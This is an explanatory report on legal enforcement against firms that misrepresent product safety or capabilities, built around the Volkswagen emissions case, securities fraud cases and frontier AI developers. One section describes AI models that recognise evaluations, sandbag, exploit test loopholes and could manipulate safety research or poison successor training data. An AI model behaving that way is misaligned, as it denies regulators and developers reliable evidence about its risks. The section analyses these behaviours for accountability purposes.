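# Enforcement against firms that misrepresent safety or capabilities to investors and regulators

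## What counts as deceiving an investor or a regulator?

A company misrepresents its technology when it makes a false statement about it, or a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. In law, such statements matter most when they are made to investors, who rely on them to decide whether to invest, or to regulators, who rely on them to decide whether a product may go on sale or must come off the market. For example, the founder of Theranos, an American start-up, told investors that its machines could run blood tests that they could not run, and Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed official emissions tests but exceeded the limits on the road. The question of misrepresentation now also arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they too tell investors and governments what their products can do and how dangerous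 they are.

### Four kinds of deception

A hypothetical maker of home batteries could tell investors that an independent laboratory had tested its battery for fire safety when none had. This is a false statement, which is usually the easiest kind of deception to judge.

A company could accurately announce that its battery passed the standard fire test without disclosing that eleven earlier samples failed before engineers hand-picked the twelfth. Lawyers call this a half-truth, a statement that is accurate but leaves the listener believing something false.

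Suppose the law requires a battery maker to report house fires to a safety agency within a few days. The company learns of six fires and files nothing. It has made no false statement, and its silence is wrong only because the law required a report.

Finally, the company could rig the test. Software in the battery could detect the charging pattern that the government laboratory uses and limit the current while that pattern lasts. The laboratory's readings would be accurate for the test, but the battery would run hotter in customers' homes.

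Volkswagen did much the same with cars. In *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described software that detected official emissions tests and turned on the full emission controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. Software or hardware that does this is legally called a defeat device.

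American law covers all four acts, though in different ways. The main rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948), a regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the country's securities markets. It forbids anyone, in connection with buying or selling a security, to make an untrue statement of a material fact or to leave out a material fact that other statements need in order not to mislead. It also forbids schemes and practices that work as a fraud, which can include rigging a test if the results help to sell shares.

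Deceiving an agency is a separate crime. Under section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement to the federal government ordinarily faces up to five years in prison. The same penalty applies to anyone who conceals a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", which fairly describes the battery software.

Silence is harder to classify as deception. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions, where a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning. It held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with statements. The SEC can still enforce its own reporting rules, and a different statute makes companies liable for omitting required facts from the registration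 statement they file when they offer shares to the public.

### Materiality, duty and state of mind

An inaccurate statement breaks the law only if the fact at issue is material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable investor's or regulator's decision. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, enforcement staff consider whether the misstated or omitted facts would have affected investment decisions before they open a case. The colour of the battery company's casing wouldn't change anyone's decision, but the temperature at which its cells catch fire would matter to both investors and the safety agency. Investors and regulators can differ on what matters. A slightly higher failure rate might barely affect the company's profits but still matter a great deal to an agency whose job is to prevent house fires.

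A duty to disclose is a legal obligation to volunteer a fact. It can come from a reporting rule, such as the SEC's requirement that listed companies disclose known trends likely to affect their sales or income. It can also come from a company's own statements. For example, a company that chooses to discuss its fire tests has to say enough that its words do not mislead. Where neither applies, a company may lawfully keep a fact to itself, even if that fact concerns a danger.

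Fraud also depends on what the company knew. It requires scienter, which means intent to deceive or, in most US courts, recklessness. A battery executive who has read reports of failed tests and tells investors that no tests failed intends to deceive. One who hears from an engineer that something went badly wrong, asks no questions and signs the statement anyway is probably reckless. Negligence is a lesser fault, in which the executive did not know but a reasonably careful person in that job would have found out. Under strict liability, the company is liable for the false filing or the dangerous battery even if nobody could have known about the problem. Rules against selling a product without approval commonly work this way. They are much easier to enforce than a fraud rule because the agency has to prove only what the company did, not what anyone was thinking.

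### Who enforces, and with what

Several kinds of overseer share the work in the United States, and one deception can bring a company before most of them at once.

| Overseer | Examples | What it can demand | What it can impose or win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities regulator | SEC | Regular reports; documents and testimony under subpoena | Civil penalties, disgorgement, injunctions, bans on serving as a company officer or director |
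| Certifying agency | EPA for vehicle emissions, Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft | Test results and technical descriptions before sale | Withheld or withdrawn approval, civil penalties |
| Recall agency | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Consumer Product Safety Commission | Reports of defects and injuries | Recalls, civil penalties |
| Consumer-protection agency | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | Documents and testimony through civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests made before any lawsuit | Orders to stop a practice and, in some cases, refunds or penalties |
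| Prosecutor | Department of Justice | Evidence through grand jury subpoenas and search warrants | Criminal charges, fines, prison terms, deferred prosecution agreements, monitors |
| Private plaintiff | Shareholders, customers | Documents and testimony once a lawsuit gets far enough | Damages and settlements |

A civil penalty is a fine that needs no criminal conviction. An injunction is a court order to stop doing something or, less often, to start. According to the SEC's *How Investigations Work* (2013), an injunction in a securities case can also require audits or special supervision, and anyone who violates it risks further fines or imprisonment for contempt. The SEC cannot jail anyone, but it refers possible crimes to prosecutors and often works alongside them.

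Disgorgement is an order to give up the profits made by breaking the law. Cadigan, Shah and Skey report in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (2026) that the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in June 2026 that the SEC can obtain disgorgement without proving that investors lost money. The ruling could matter when a company's value keeps rising after it lies, because its investors may not have lost anything yet. The SEC won orders for $10.8 billion in disgorgement and interest in fiscal year 2025, although a large share came from one long-running case.

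For a company that needs permission to sell, losing approval can hurt more than a fine. The EPA cannot certify a car that contains a defeat device, and manufacturers may not sell a car in the United States without a certificate. A recall also covers products that customers already own, and a regulator can reject the company's recall plan. California rejected Volkswagen's plan for its 2-litre diesels in January 2016, and the EPA agreed, according to *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*.

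A deferred prosecution agreement is a middle option between prosecuting a company and letting it go. Prosecutors file a charge but later drop it if the company pays, reforms and stays out of trouble. The agreement may also place a corporate monitor inside the company, an outsider who checks that it keeps to the terms. Monitoring is one of the few sanctions that let the authorities keep seeing what happens inside the company.

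### The firm holds the evidence

Regulators start from a weak position because the company has the test results, the engineers and the emails. The Clean Air Act explicitly relies on the manufacturer to certify to the EPA that its vehicles will meet the standard. Subpoenas help only once somebody suspects something. SEC staff, for instance, begin with voluntary interviews and need a formal order of investigation before they can compel testimony. Lying to an agency is a crime partly because the agency cannot check every submission and needs to deter false ones.

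How far an agency depends on the firm varies from one industry to another. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results before and during testing. In both industries the government sees into the work before the public meets the risk. AI developers face far lighter obligations. Even California and New York, whose recent laws expressly cover models that a developer uses internally, ask for confidential summaries of risk and not for the evaluation data underneath. (An evaluation, in this field, is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do.)

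### What is different about AI developers

A car maker has to sell its cars to profit from them, and anyone with the right equipment can then measure the exhaust. An AI developer, however, can get a great deal of value from a model it never sells. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. Some internal use is already routine. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases, and Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used the Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development.

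A publicly released model leaves traces that the developer does not control, such as user complaints, academic studies and press reports. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces none of these, so outsiders learn about it only when the company tells them. The internal version may also differ from the public one. For research, companies often keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. A developer could therefore accurately tell a regulator that its product refuses to help with weapons while its own staff use a version that refuses nothing. Whether that is a half-truth would depend on what the developer's words led the regulator to believe. Developers also have a motive to keep quiet, because admitting that they run models with little human supervision may attract unwanted scrutiny, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge.

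Testing is the other difficulty. An exhaust analyser gives a number that can be compared with a legal limit, but no test is as definite about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that a failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low, particularly when the testers had limited access or resources. They also report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

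Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous makes fraud harder to prove but does not rule it out. A developer that does not know whether its model is dangerous cannot knowingly lie about the danger, but it does know which tests it ran, what they found and how much its own researchers trusted the results, and it can lie about any of these. The statement "Our tests found no serious risk" can be accurate and still mislead a regulator who does not know that the tests were short or that the researchers doubted them.

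### A deceptive firm and a deceptive model

People also call AI models "deceptive", which invites confusion. Bengio and colleagues found that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. Sandbagging is when a model or its developer deliberately hides a capability by making the model underperform on an evaluation.

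An AI model that behaves well only when tested looks, from the outside, much like Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests. Volkswagen produced that software, but a model can learn similar behavior in training without anyone at the developer wanting or noticing it. Scienter, the state of mind required for fraud, depends on what people at the company knew when the company made its statements, so a court judging the developer for fraud does not need to decide whether the model intended anything.

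Suppose a model scores low on a test of hacking skill because it detects that it is being tested. If the developer trained it to do so, the developer has rigged the test, and the deception is as clear as in the battery software case. If researchers saw signs that the score understated the model's ability and the company reports the score without mentioning them, that is an ordinary half-truth. If the company reports the signs along with the score, it has deceived nobody. A developer can also lie about a model that behaves the same in tests as elsewhere.

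The hardest case is a developer that gives the regulator a false picture in good faith, which becomes more likely as developers hand more of their safety work to models. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) could manipulate safety research or poison the data that trains its successors. They want developers to disclose how internally used models score on tests of whether they can tell they are being evaluated, which would at least let a regulator judge how far to trust the other results. A company that unknowingly submits evidence its own model has corrupted has not committed fraud. It may have been negligent, depending on how much checking anyone could reasonably expect when the available tests are this unreliable.

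## How does securities law punish false claims about technology and safety?

A shareholder who sues for fraud under Rule 10b-5 must prove that the defendant made a false or misleading statement about a material fact with scienter, that the shareholder relied on the statement when buying or selling, and that the shareholder lost money because of it. Open Casebook, a collection of free law-school texts, notes that these elements closely match those of ordinary fraud.

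If the home-battery company invents an independent fire test, the shareholder can easily prove that the claim was false. To prove scienter, the shareholder needs an email or a witness showing that executives knew there had been no test. Reliance is simpler to prove if the shares trade on a busy exchange, because courts will usually presume that the market price reflected the lie, so a buyer need not have read it. An investor in a private company can't rely on a market price and must show that the lie itself persuaded them.

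Proving loss can be a bigger obstacle for shareholders. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that paying an inflated price is not in itself a loss. Shareholders usually have to show that the share price fell when the truth came out, so they may have no claim over a dangerous battery that has not yet caught fire.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made shareholder suits harder to bring. Shareholders' complaints must now state specific facts that strongly suggest scienter. Shareholders generally cannot demand the company's documents until a judge rules that the complaint is sufficient, although those documents usually contain the best evidence of what executives knew. The SEC, by contrast, can subpoena documents before it sues, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

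### When carelessness is enough

The SEC can also use Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers people who offer or sell securities. Its wording is close to that of Rule 10b-5. But in *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980), a case about a product that did not exist, the Supreme Court held that parts of Section 17(a) do not require scienter.

Two salesmen at a brokerage told customers that Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care business, would start selling a new small car within six weeks. Lawn-A-Mat had no plans to make a car and was losing money. Its lawyer called the salesmen's supervisor, Aaron, twice to complain. Aaron promised that the false statements would stop, but all he did was tell one of the salesmen about the complaint.

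A trial judge found that Aaron had intentionally failed to stop the salesmen. The appeals court ruled that the SEC needed to prove only negligence under every provision. The Supreme Court disagreed in part, holding that the SEC must prove scienter, or intent to deceive, under Rule 10b-5 and under Section 17(a)(1), which forbids schemes to defraud. The SEC does not have to prove it under Section 17(a)(2), which forbids obtaining money through an untrue or misleading statement, or under Section 17(a)(3), which forbids practices that work as a fraud on buyers. The justices reasoned that words such as "device" and "scheme" describe deliberate conduct, while the other two clauses describe a false statement or its effect on investors.

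The Supreme Court ruled in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* that investors cannot sue for mere negligence under Rule 10b-5, and most appeals courts do not let them sue under Section 17(a) at all.

Section 11 of the 1933 Act, which covers the registration statement for a public offering, is stricter still. If that document contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the rules require, buyers can recover their losses from the company without proving intent or even carelessness. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. The company doesn't have that defense, but it can reduce what it owes by proving that the share price fell for some other reason. Buyers must trace their shares to that registration statement.

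| Provision | What it covers | State of mind | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Statements and schemes connected with buying or selling any security | Scienter | SEC, prosecutors, investors |
| Section 17(a)(1) | Schemes to defraud when offering or selling securities | Scienter | SEC, prosecutors |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | Money obtained through misleading statements; practices that work as a fraud on buyers | Negligence, in SEC cases | SEC, prosecutors |
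| Section 11 | Registration statements for public offerings | None needed against the company | Buyers of the registered shares |

### How likely, and how bad?

All of these provisions require a material fact. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what a company had told shareholders before a vote, the Supreme Court required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important. It added that the fact should significantly change the "total mix" of information available, so a fact that everyone already knows is not material.

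That standard is hard to apply to an event that may never happen. The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), in which a company had publicly denied merger talks that were under way. Shareholders who sold after the denials missed the higher price the buyer later paid. The Court held that the importance of merger talks depends on how likely the merger is and how much it would matter to the company. Lawyers call this the probability/magnitude test, and it can also be applied to accidents.

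Suppose the battery company is worth $10 billion, and its engineers find a flaw with a 1% chance of causing fires that would bankrupt it. The expected loss to shareholders is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. The company also has a 90% chance of losing a $50 million order, for an expected loss of $45 million. By this measure the flaw matters more than twice as much as the order, even though the fires will probably never happen. A company therefore cannot dismiss a danger as immaterial just because it is unlikely.

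But the outcome depends heavily on the probability. If the engineers put the chance of fires at one in 100,000, the expected loss falls to $100,000, which hardly any investor in a $10 billion company would care about. Nobody can measure such a probability precisely for an accident that has never happened, and the company itself makes the estimate. Courts do not literally multiply probability by loss. The Supreme Court set no threshold above which a risk becomes material, and a reasonable investor might worry more about ruin than the expected loss would suggest.

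### What a company can say without committing fraud

Judges treat vague promotional claims, such as calling a battery "the future of energy," as puffery and assume that no reasonable investor relies on them. They often treat "We take safety seriously" the same way. The claim "Every battery passed an independent fire test" is not puffery, because a court can check whether it is true.

Securities law protects honest opinions more than statements of fact. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal, and the government later sued it over payments from those drug makers. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion. "We believe our battery is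 safe" would be a lie if the executives did not believe it. If they believed it but nobody had tested the battery, the statement could still be misleading, because investors would expect some testing behind it. The company would not have to disclose every doubt. The Court gave the example of a single junior lawyer who disagrees with six senior colleagues, and a court could treat one worried engineer the same way.

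Silence can be legally safer than a misleading statement. Macquarie Infrastructure stored a heavy fuel oil that typically contains about 3% sulphur, but its offering documents did not discuss an international rule that was due to cap the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5%. Its share price fell 41% when it announced that customers were giving up storage space. Investors sued over the omission, but the US Supreme Court ruled that a pure omission is not enough for such a suit. SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Court, quotes the opinion's comparison with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing to his parents is a pure omission, while telling them that he had dessert is a half-truth. A company that never mentions fire tests may therefore be safer from shareholder suits than one that describes only some of them.

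The 1995 act created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as "our next battery will not overheat". It protects a listed company from private suits if the company attached meaningful warnings to the prediction, or if the investors cannot prove that the company knew the prediction was false. Courts often reject a warning that something might happen when it already has. The safe harbour does not cover claims about the present, such as "our battery does not overheat", or cases brought by the SEC or prosecutors.

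The safe harbour also excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic could not rely on it for statements connected with its own offering. ABC News reports in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares* (2026) that the company's filing for the offering spends 90 pages on risk. Careful drafting would still help a company in that position, because courts have long held that specific warnings can make a prediction less misleading.

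### Private companies and the SEC's penalties

Securities fraud law covers private companies as well as listed ones. Rule 10b-5 applies to "any person" and "any security", including shares that a start-up sells privately to a few venture capital funds. But private companies avoid the regular reports that listed companies file, and they face no Section 11 claims if they never register an offering. They therefore make fewer statements that anyone can challenge, and fewer people see those statements.

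George Jarkesy raised about $24 million for two funds from 120 "accredited" investors, a supposedly sophisticated group that includes financial institutions and wealthy individuals. The SEC accused him of lying about the funds' strategies, auditor and broker, and of inflating their value to collect higher fees. One of the SEC's own judges heard the case, without a jury, and in 2020 the agency ordered Jarkesy and his firm to pay a $300,000 penalty.

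The Supreme Court overturned that approach in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). It held that a defendant has a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, because the penalties are meant to punish and the claim closely resembles ordinary fraud. The SEC must now seek them in federal court unless the defendant settles. The ruling did not reduce the penalties, which can reach $725,000 per violation and which the SEC can still seek when nobody lost money. But the agency lost a forum where it could use hearsay that a federal court would exclude and where appeals courts had to defer to the agency's factual findings. In a case about a complicated technology, it will have to convince jurors that the technology did not work as the company claimed.

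The Court narrowed the consequences for other agencies in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service explains in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) that the Federal Communications Commission may still issue penalty orders without a jury, because nobody has to pay until the government wins a full jury trial. Congress could copy that design for a new regulator. The rules for disgorgement may also change. Cadigan and colleagues report that Justice Clarence Thomas, in a separate opinion in the June 2026 disgorgement case, argued that defendants should have a right to a jury in disgorgement cases too, but the Court has not decided the point.

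### Theranos, Nikola and Vale

Theranos, a private company, raised more than $700 million, according to a complaint the SEC filed in March 2018. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, told investors that its small analyser could run a full range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. The SEC alleged that the analyser could run only a few kinds of test and that Theranos ran most patients' tests on other manufacturers' machines. Holmes also falsely claimed that the US military was using the technology in Afghanistan.

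Former laboratory employees helped expose Theranos by talking to John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose first article appeared in October 2015. Investors had received reports carrying the logo of Pfizer, which had not endorsed them, and Elizabeth Holmes admitted at her trial that she had added the logo herself. This was some of the clearest evidence of intent, because even a sincere belief that the failing machine would work one day would not explain adding another company's logo.

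Holmes settled with the SEC for a $500,000 penalty and a ten-year ban on running a listed company, and she gave up voting control of Theranos. A jury convicted her in January 2022 of defrauding investors, and the judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. Prosecutors had used the wire fraud statute, which covers schemes to cheat people out of money through electronic communications, whether or not they involve securities.

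In 2016 Trevor Milton, founder of the American truck maker Nikola, unveiled the Nikola One as a working vehicle, although it could not move under its own power. In 2018 the company published a video of the truck "in motion" on a road. The crew had towed it up a slope and let it roll down. Hindenburg Research, an investment firm that had bet on Nikola's share price falling, revealed this in September 2020, three months after Nikola went public by merging with a listed shell company. Nikola replied that it had never said the truck was moving under its own power. That was literally accurate, but the video's description was a clear example of a half-truth.

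Milton could not claim ignorance as easily as an executive who relies on other people's test results, because he had promoted the truck himself and his colleagues knew it was unfinished. Nikola agreed in December 2021 to pay the SEC $125 million. A jury convicted Milton of securities fraud and wire fraud in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, while Milton was free pending appeal, which ended his criminal punishment but did not undo the company's settlement.

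Vale, a Brazilian mining company whose shares also trade in New York, assured investors in its public reports that it followed strict international safety practices and that all its dams had certificates of stability. In January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near the town of Brumadinho and killed 270 people.

After the collapse exposed Vale's claims, investigators examined its past records. The SEC sued in April 2022, alleging that Vale had known for years that the dam did not meet accepted safety standards and had manipulated audits to obtain the dam's certificates. According to the complaint, Vale removed an auditor whose calculations showed that the dam was not stable enough, and another firm then certified it. If so, the statement that every dam had a certificate was accurate but badly misleading, because investors would assume that the auditors had been free to refuse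 one.

Vale settled in March 2023 without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested the evidence. It agreed to pay $55.9 million, of which $25 million was a civil penalty and the rest disgorgement and interest. At the time, SEC policy barred companies that settled from publicly denying the allegations. *Setting the Tone*, by the law firm Armstrong Teasdale, reports that the SEC dropped this policy in May 2026. A company can now settle and then publicly deny the allegations, which makes the settlement a weaker public record of what happened.

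### Does it protect anyone besides shareholders?

Theranos gave patients unreliable blood tests and the collapse of Vale's dam killed 270 people, but the SEC's cases were about what the companies had told investors. One objection is that securities law protects shareholders and addresses danger to the public only incidentally.

Rule 10b-5 offers nothing to a patient who never bought shares. The jury that convicted Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes of defrauding investors acquitted her of defrauding patients. A separate jury convicted her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of both, but under the wire fraud statute. The SEC did not stop Theranos's testing either. The federal agency that oversees medical laboratories had revoked the certificate of the company's California laboratory in 2016, almost two years before the SEC sued. In Brazil, Vale agreed in 2021 to pay about $7 billion to repair and compensate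 for the damage from its dam collapse, more than a hundred times what it later paid the SEC.

The probability/magnitude test has the same bias. If the battery company's fires would also do $40 billion of damage to other people's property, its shareholders would still lose no more than the $10 billion their shares are worth. At a 1% chance, the expected harm to everyone else is $400 million, but the test counts that harm only where it would cost the company money. When the potential harm is many times the company's value, the test leaves most of it out.

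No American agency was responsible for the safety of Vale's dam in Brazil, but the SEC could act because Vale had sold securities to Americans while making claims about its dams. The SEC will also be able to act against any other company that needs outside money, talks about safety, and would lose a lot if the danger became known. Many technology companies fit that description, especially those with a single product. Securities law is much weaker against a company that says nothing about a danger or would lose little if it became known. Even a successful case usually comes after the harm, and it cannot take a product off the market, as the regulators that dealt with Volkswagen's cars could.

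The SEC's current plans may widen this gap. *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (A&O Shearman, 2026) reports that the agency's chair, Paul Atkins, wants materiality, by which he means importance to investors' financial decisions, to be the only standard for what companies must disclose. He has also suggested protecting companies from some shareholder suits over failing to report how highly publicised events affect their business, according to *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (Corso, 2026). Both ideas could reduce how often a company must disclose a danger, though neither would allow it to lie about one.

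## How was emissions cheating found, proved and punished?

Emissions regulators can step in earlier than the SEC because a manufacturer must apply to the EPA for a new certificate for its cars every model year. But the EPA relies largely on the manufacturer's own test results, and Volkswagen got its rigged diesels certified for seven model years before anyone caught it.

### How a car gets its certificate

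Technicians run the official test on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. They drive the car through a fixed pattern of speeds and analyse the exhaust. The main American pattern, FTP-75, imitates a city journey. It lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres an hour. The pattern is public and the same for every manufacturer, so any laboratory can repeat the test, but manufacturers also know in advance how fast the car will be going at each second.

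A manufacturer may let software weaken emission controls in some situations, for example to protect the engine from damage or while the engine is starting. But according to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, the manufacturer must list every such device in its application, with the readings it responds to and the reason for having it (ICCT, 2016). This requirement makes cheating easier to prove, because if the EPA finds a device that the manufacturer left out, it can bring a case over the omission alone, without showing why the engineers wrote the software.

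The Clean Air Act also bans making, selling or installing a defeat device. In 2015 the maximum penalty was $37,500 for each car sold without a valid certificate and $3,750 for each defeat device. The EPA's first notice to Volkswagen covered about 482,000 cars, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. For that many cars, the company faced up to $18 billion for the sales and another $1.8 billion for the devices.

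### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

*How They Did It* (2017), by Contag, Li and colleagues, computer scientists in Germany and California, is the most detailed public account of the software. They studied the code of the engine control unit, the small computer that runs a car's engine, along with technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. Bosch, a German parts supplier, made the unit and wrote its code, and Volkswagen adjusted the settings for each model.

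The software treated every journey as a possible test until something ruled that out. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. It accepted temperatures from −50 to 140°C, so nearly every car set off in test mode, with its emission controls fully on.

The software then compared the distance the car had covered with the time that had passed. A car on an official test follows a known pattern of speeds, so its distance at any moment is predictable. The software stored upper and lower limits on that distance for each of several tests. Once the car had gone outside the limits for every stored test, as it would if it covered 20 kilometres on a motorway in the first ten minutes, the software switched to road mode. It could also switch after the engine had run for a set time or turned a set number of times.

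This design guarded against the software wrongly switching to road mode in the laboratory, which would have made the car fail the test. If the software wrongly stayed in test mode on the road, the car just ran clean for longer.

Volkswagen kept improving its software's ability to detect emissions tests. Versions from 2005 and 2006 stored no test patterns, those from 2007 stored five, and later ones stored up to ten. Software dated December 2014 also checked the steering wheel, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered. For the three least precise patterns, the software ruled out a test if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for over a second. California's regulator was investigating Volkswagen's emissions by then.

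In road mode, the software changed how the engine injected fuel and, in many versions, how much exhaust gas went back into the engine. Recirculating exhaust cuts nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. New York's attorney general alleged that in normal use Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles, although the rules required 120,000. Letting the cars pollute more on the road made the filters last longer, which gave Volkswagen a commercial reason to do it.

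Contag and colleagues also wrote a program that searches engine code for this kind of distance check. It analysed 924 versions of Volkswagen's software, taking less than two minutes each on average. It found a potential defeat device in 406, and at least one test pattern was active in 333 of those. These figures do not show what share of Volkswagen's cars cheated, because the researchers analysed whatever code they could get from tuners and from Volkswagen's website for repair shops.

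The program could find only devices built like Volkswagen's, so the researchers had to find a much simpler one in the Fiat 500X by hand. It was essentially a timer that made the car clean its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The standard European test lasted about 20 minutes.

### The road tests that exposed Volkswagen

The ICCT began the investigation to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could stay within strict American limits on real roads. It was not looking for fraud, and nobody had yet read the cars' code. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who had proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*).

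In spring 2013 the engineers fitted portable measuring equipment to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW, and drove the cars on five routes in California. Their report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), gives the results without brand names.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory |
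|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly rural route | Not tested |

The laboratory results mattered as much as the road results. The engineers had planned to test near their university or in Florida, but they found suitable cars in southern California, where CARB, the state's air regulator, had a certification laboratory. There they ran the two Volkswagens through the official test and checked the portable equipment against CARB's instruments. These checks made it hard to blame the road results on faulty equipment or a broken car. The BMW showed that a diesel could stay within the limit on most roads.

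Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating and warned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars they tested. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, later wrote that "serendipity" had played a major role and that CARB had "carried the torch".

CARB opened its own investigation in May 2014. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen spent the following year blaming technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update that it said would solve the problem. CARB tested updated cars in 2015 and found only a limited improvement. When it later pleaded guilty, Volkswagen admitted that it had also used the update to make the defeat device more precise, by having it track the angle of the steering wheel.

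CARB then widened its tests and ruled out Volkswagen's explanations one by one. The two regulators said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company could explain the emissions. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his supervisors and told CARB that the cars behaved differently on the road. The company formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen disclosed that three generations of its cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests.

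Volkswagen explained the emissions measurements only when regulators threatened to withhold approval, after 15 months of questions had failed to get an answer. The EPA could withhold a certificate for as long as it remained unconvinced, whereas to impose a fine it would have had to prove a violation, and Volkswagen could have contested the evidence for years. Volkswagen lost sales with each week of delay and could end the delay only by giving an explanation that fitted the measurements. Regulators could make this threat only because they already had measurements that the company could not explain. When they had only laboratory results, they had approved the same cars year after year.

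### What it cost Volkswagen, its managers and its investors

In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States. About $10 billion of that was for buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners, and most of the rest was for reducing pollution and promoting electric vehicles. The first repair regulators approved, for 2015 models, cut the excess emissions by only 80 to 90%, according to CARB.

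In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and accepted a corporate monitor for three years. The obstruction charge arose because employees had deleted documents after learning that lawyers were about to order staff to keep them. The company paid a separate $1.5 billion to settle civil penalties. More than half a million cars were involved, so the civil settlement came to less than $3,000 a car, under a tenth of the legal maximum for selling a car without a valid certificate.

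American prosecutors had more trouble reaching the people responsible. James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who lived in California, pleaded guilty and received 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, who had managed the company's environmental office in Michigan, received seven years after the FBI arrested him at the end of a holiday in Florida. Prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, the company's former chief executive, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

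German courts moved much more slowly. In 2023 a Munich court gave Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's Audi brand, a suspended sentence after he confessed to fraud by negligence for letting sales of manipulated cars continue. In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. The former head of diesel development was sentenced to four and a half years in prison and another defendant to two years and seven months, while the other two received suspended sentences. All four could appeal. Winterkorn's trial opened in September 2024 but stopped within weeks, after he was injured in an accident at home. Almost ten years passed between the company's admission and the Braunschweig verdict, so a manager would have had reason to think prison unlikely.

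Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in the two trading days after the EPA's announcement. The SEC did not sue until March 2019. It alleged that Volkswagen had raised more than $13 billion from American investors in 2014 and 2015, through bonds and other debt, while senior executives knew about the cheating. The SEC said investors had accepted interest rates that were too low because they did not know how much the company might have to pay in penalties. The judge asked why the agency had taken so long, since Volkswagen had pleaded guilty two years earlier.

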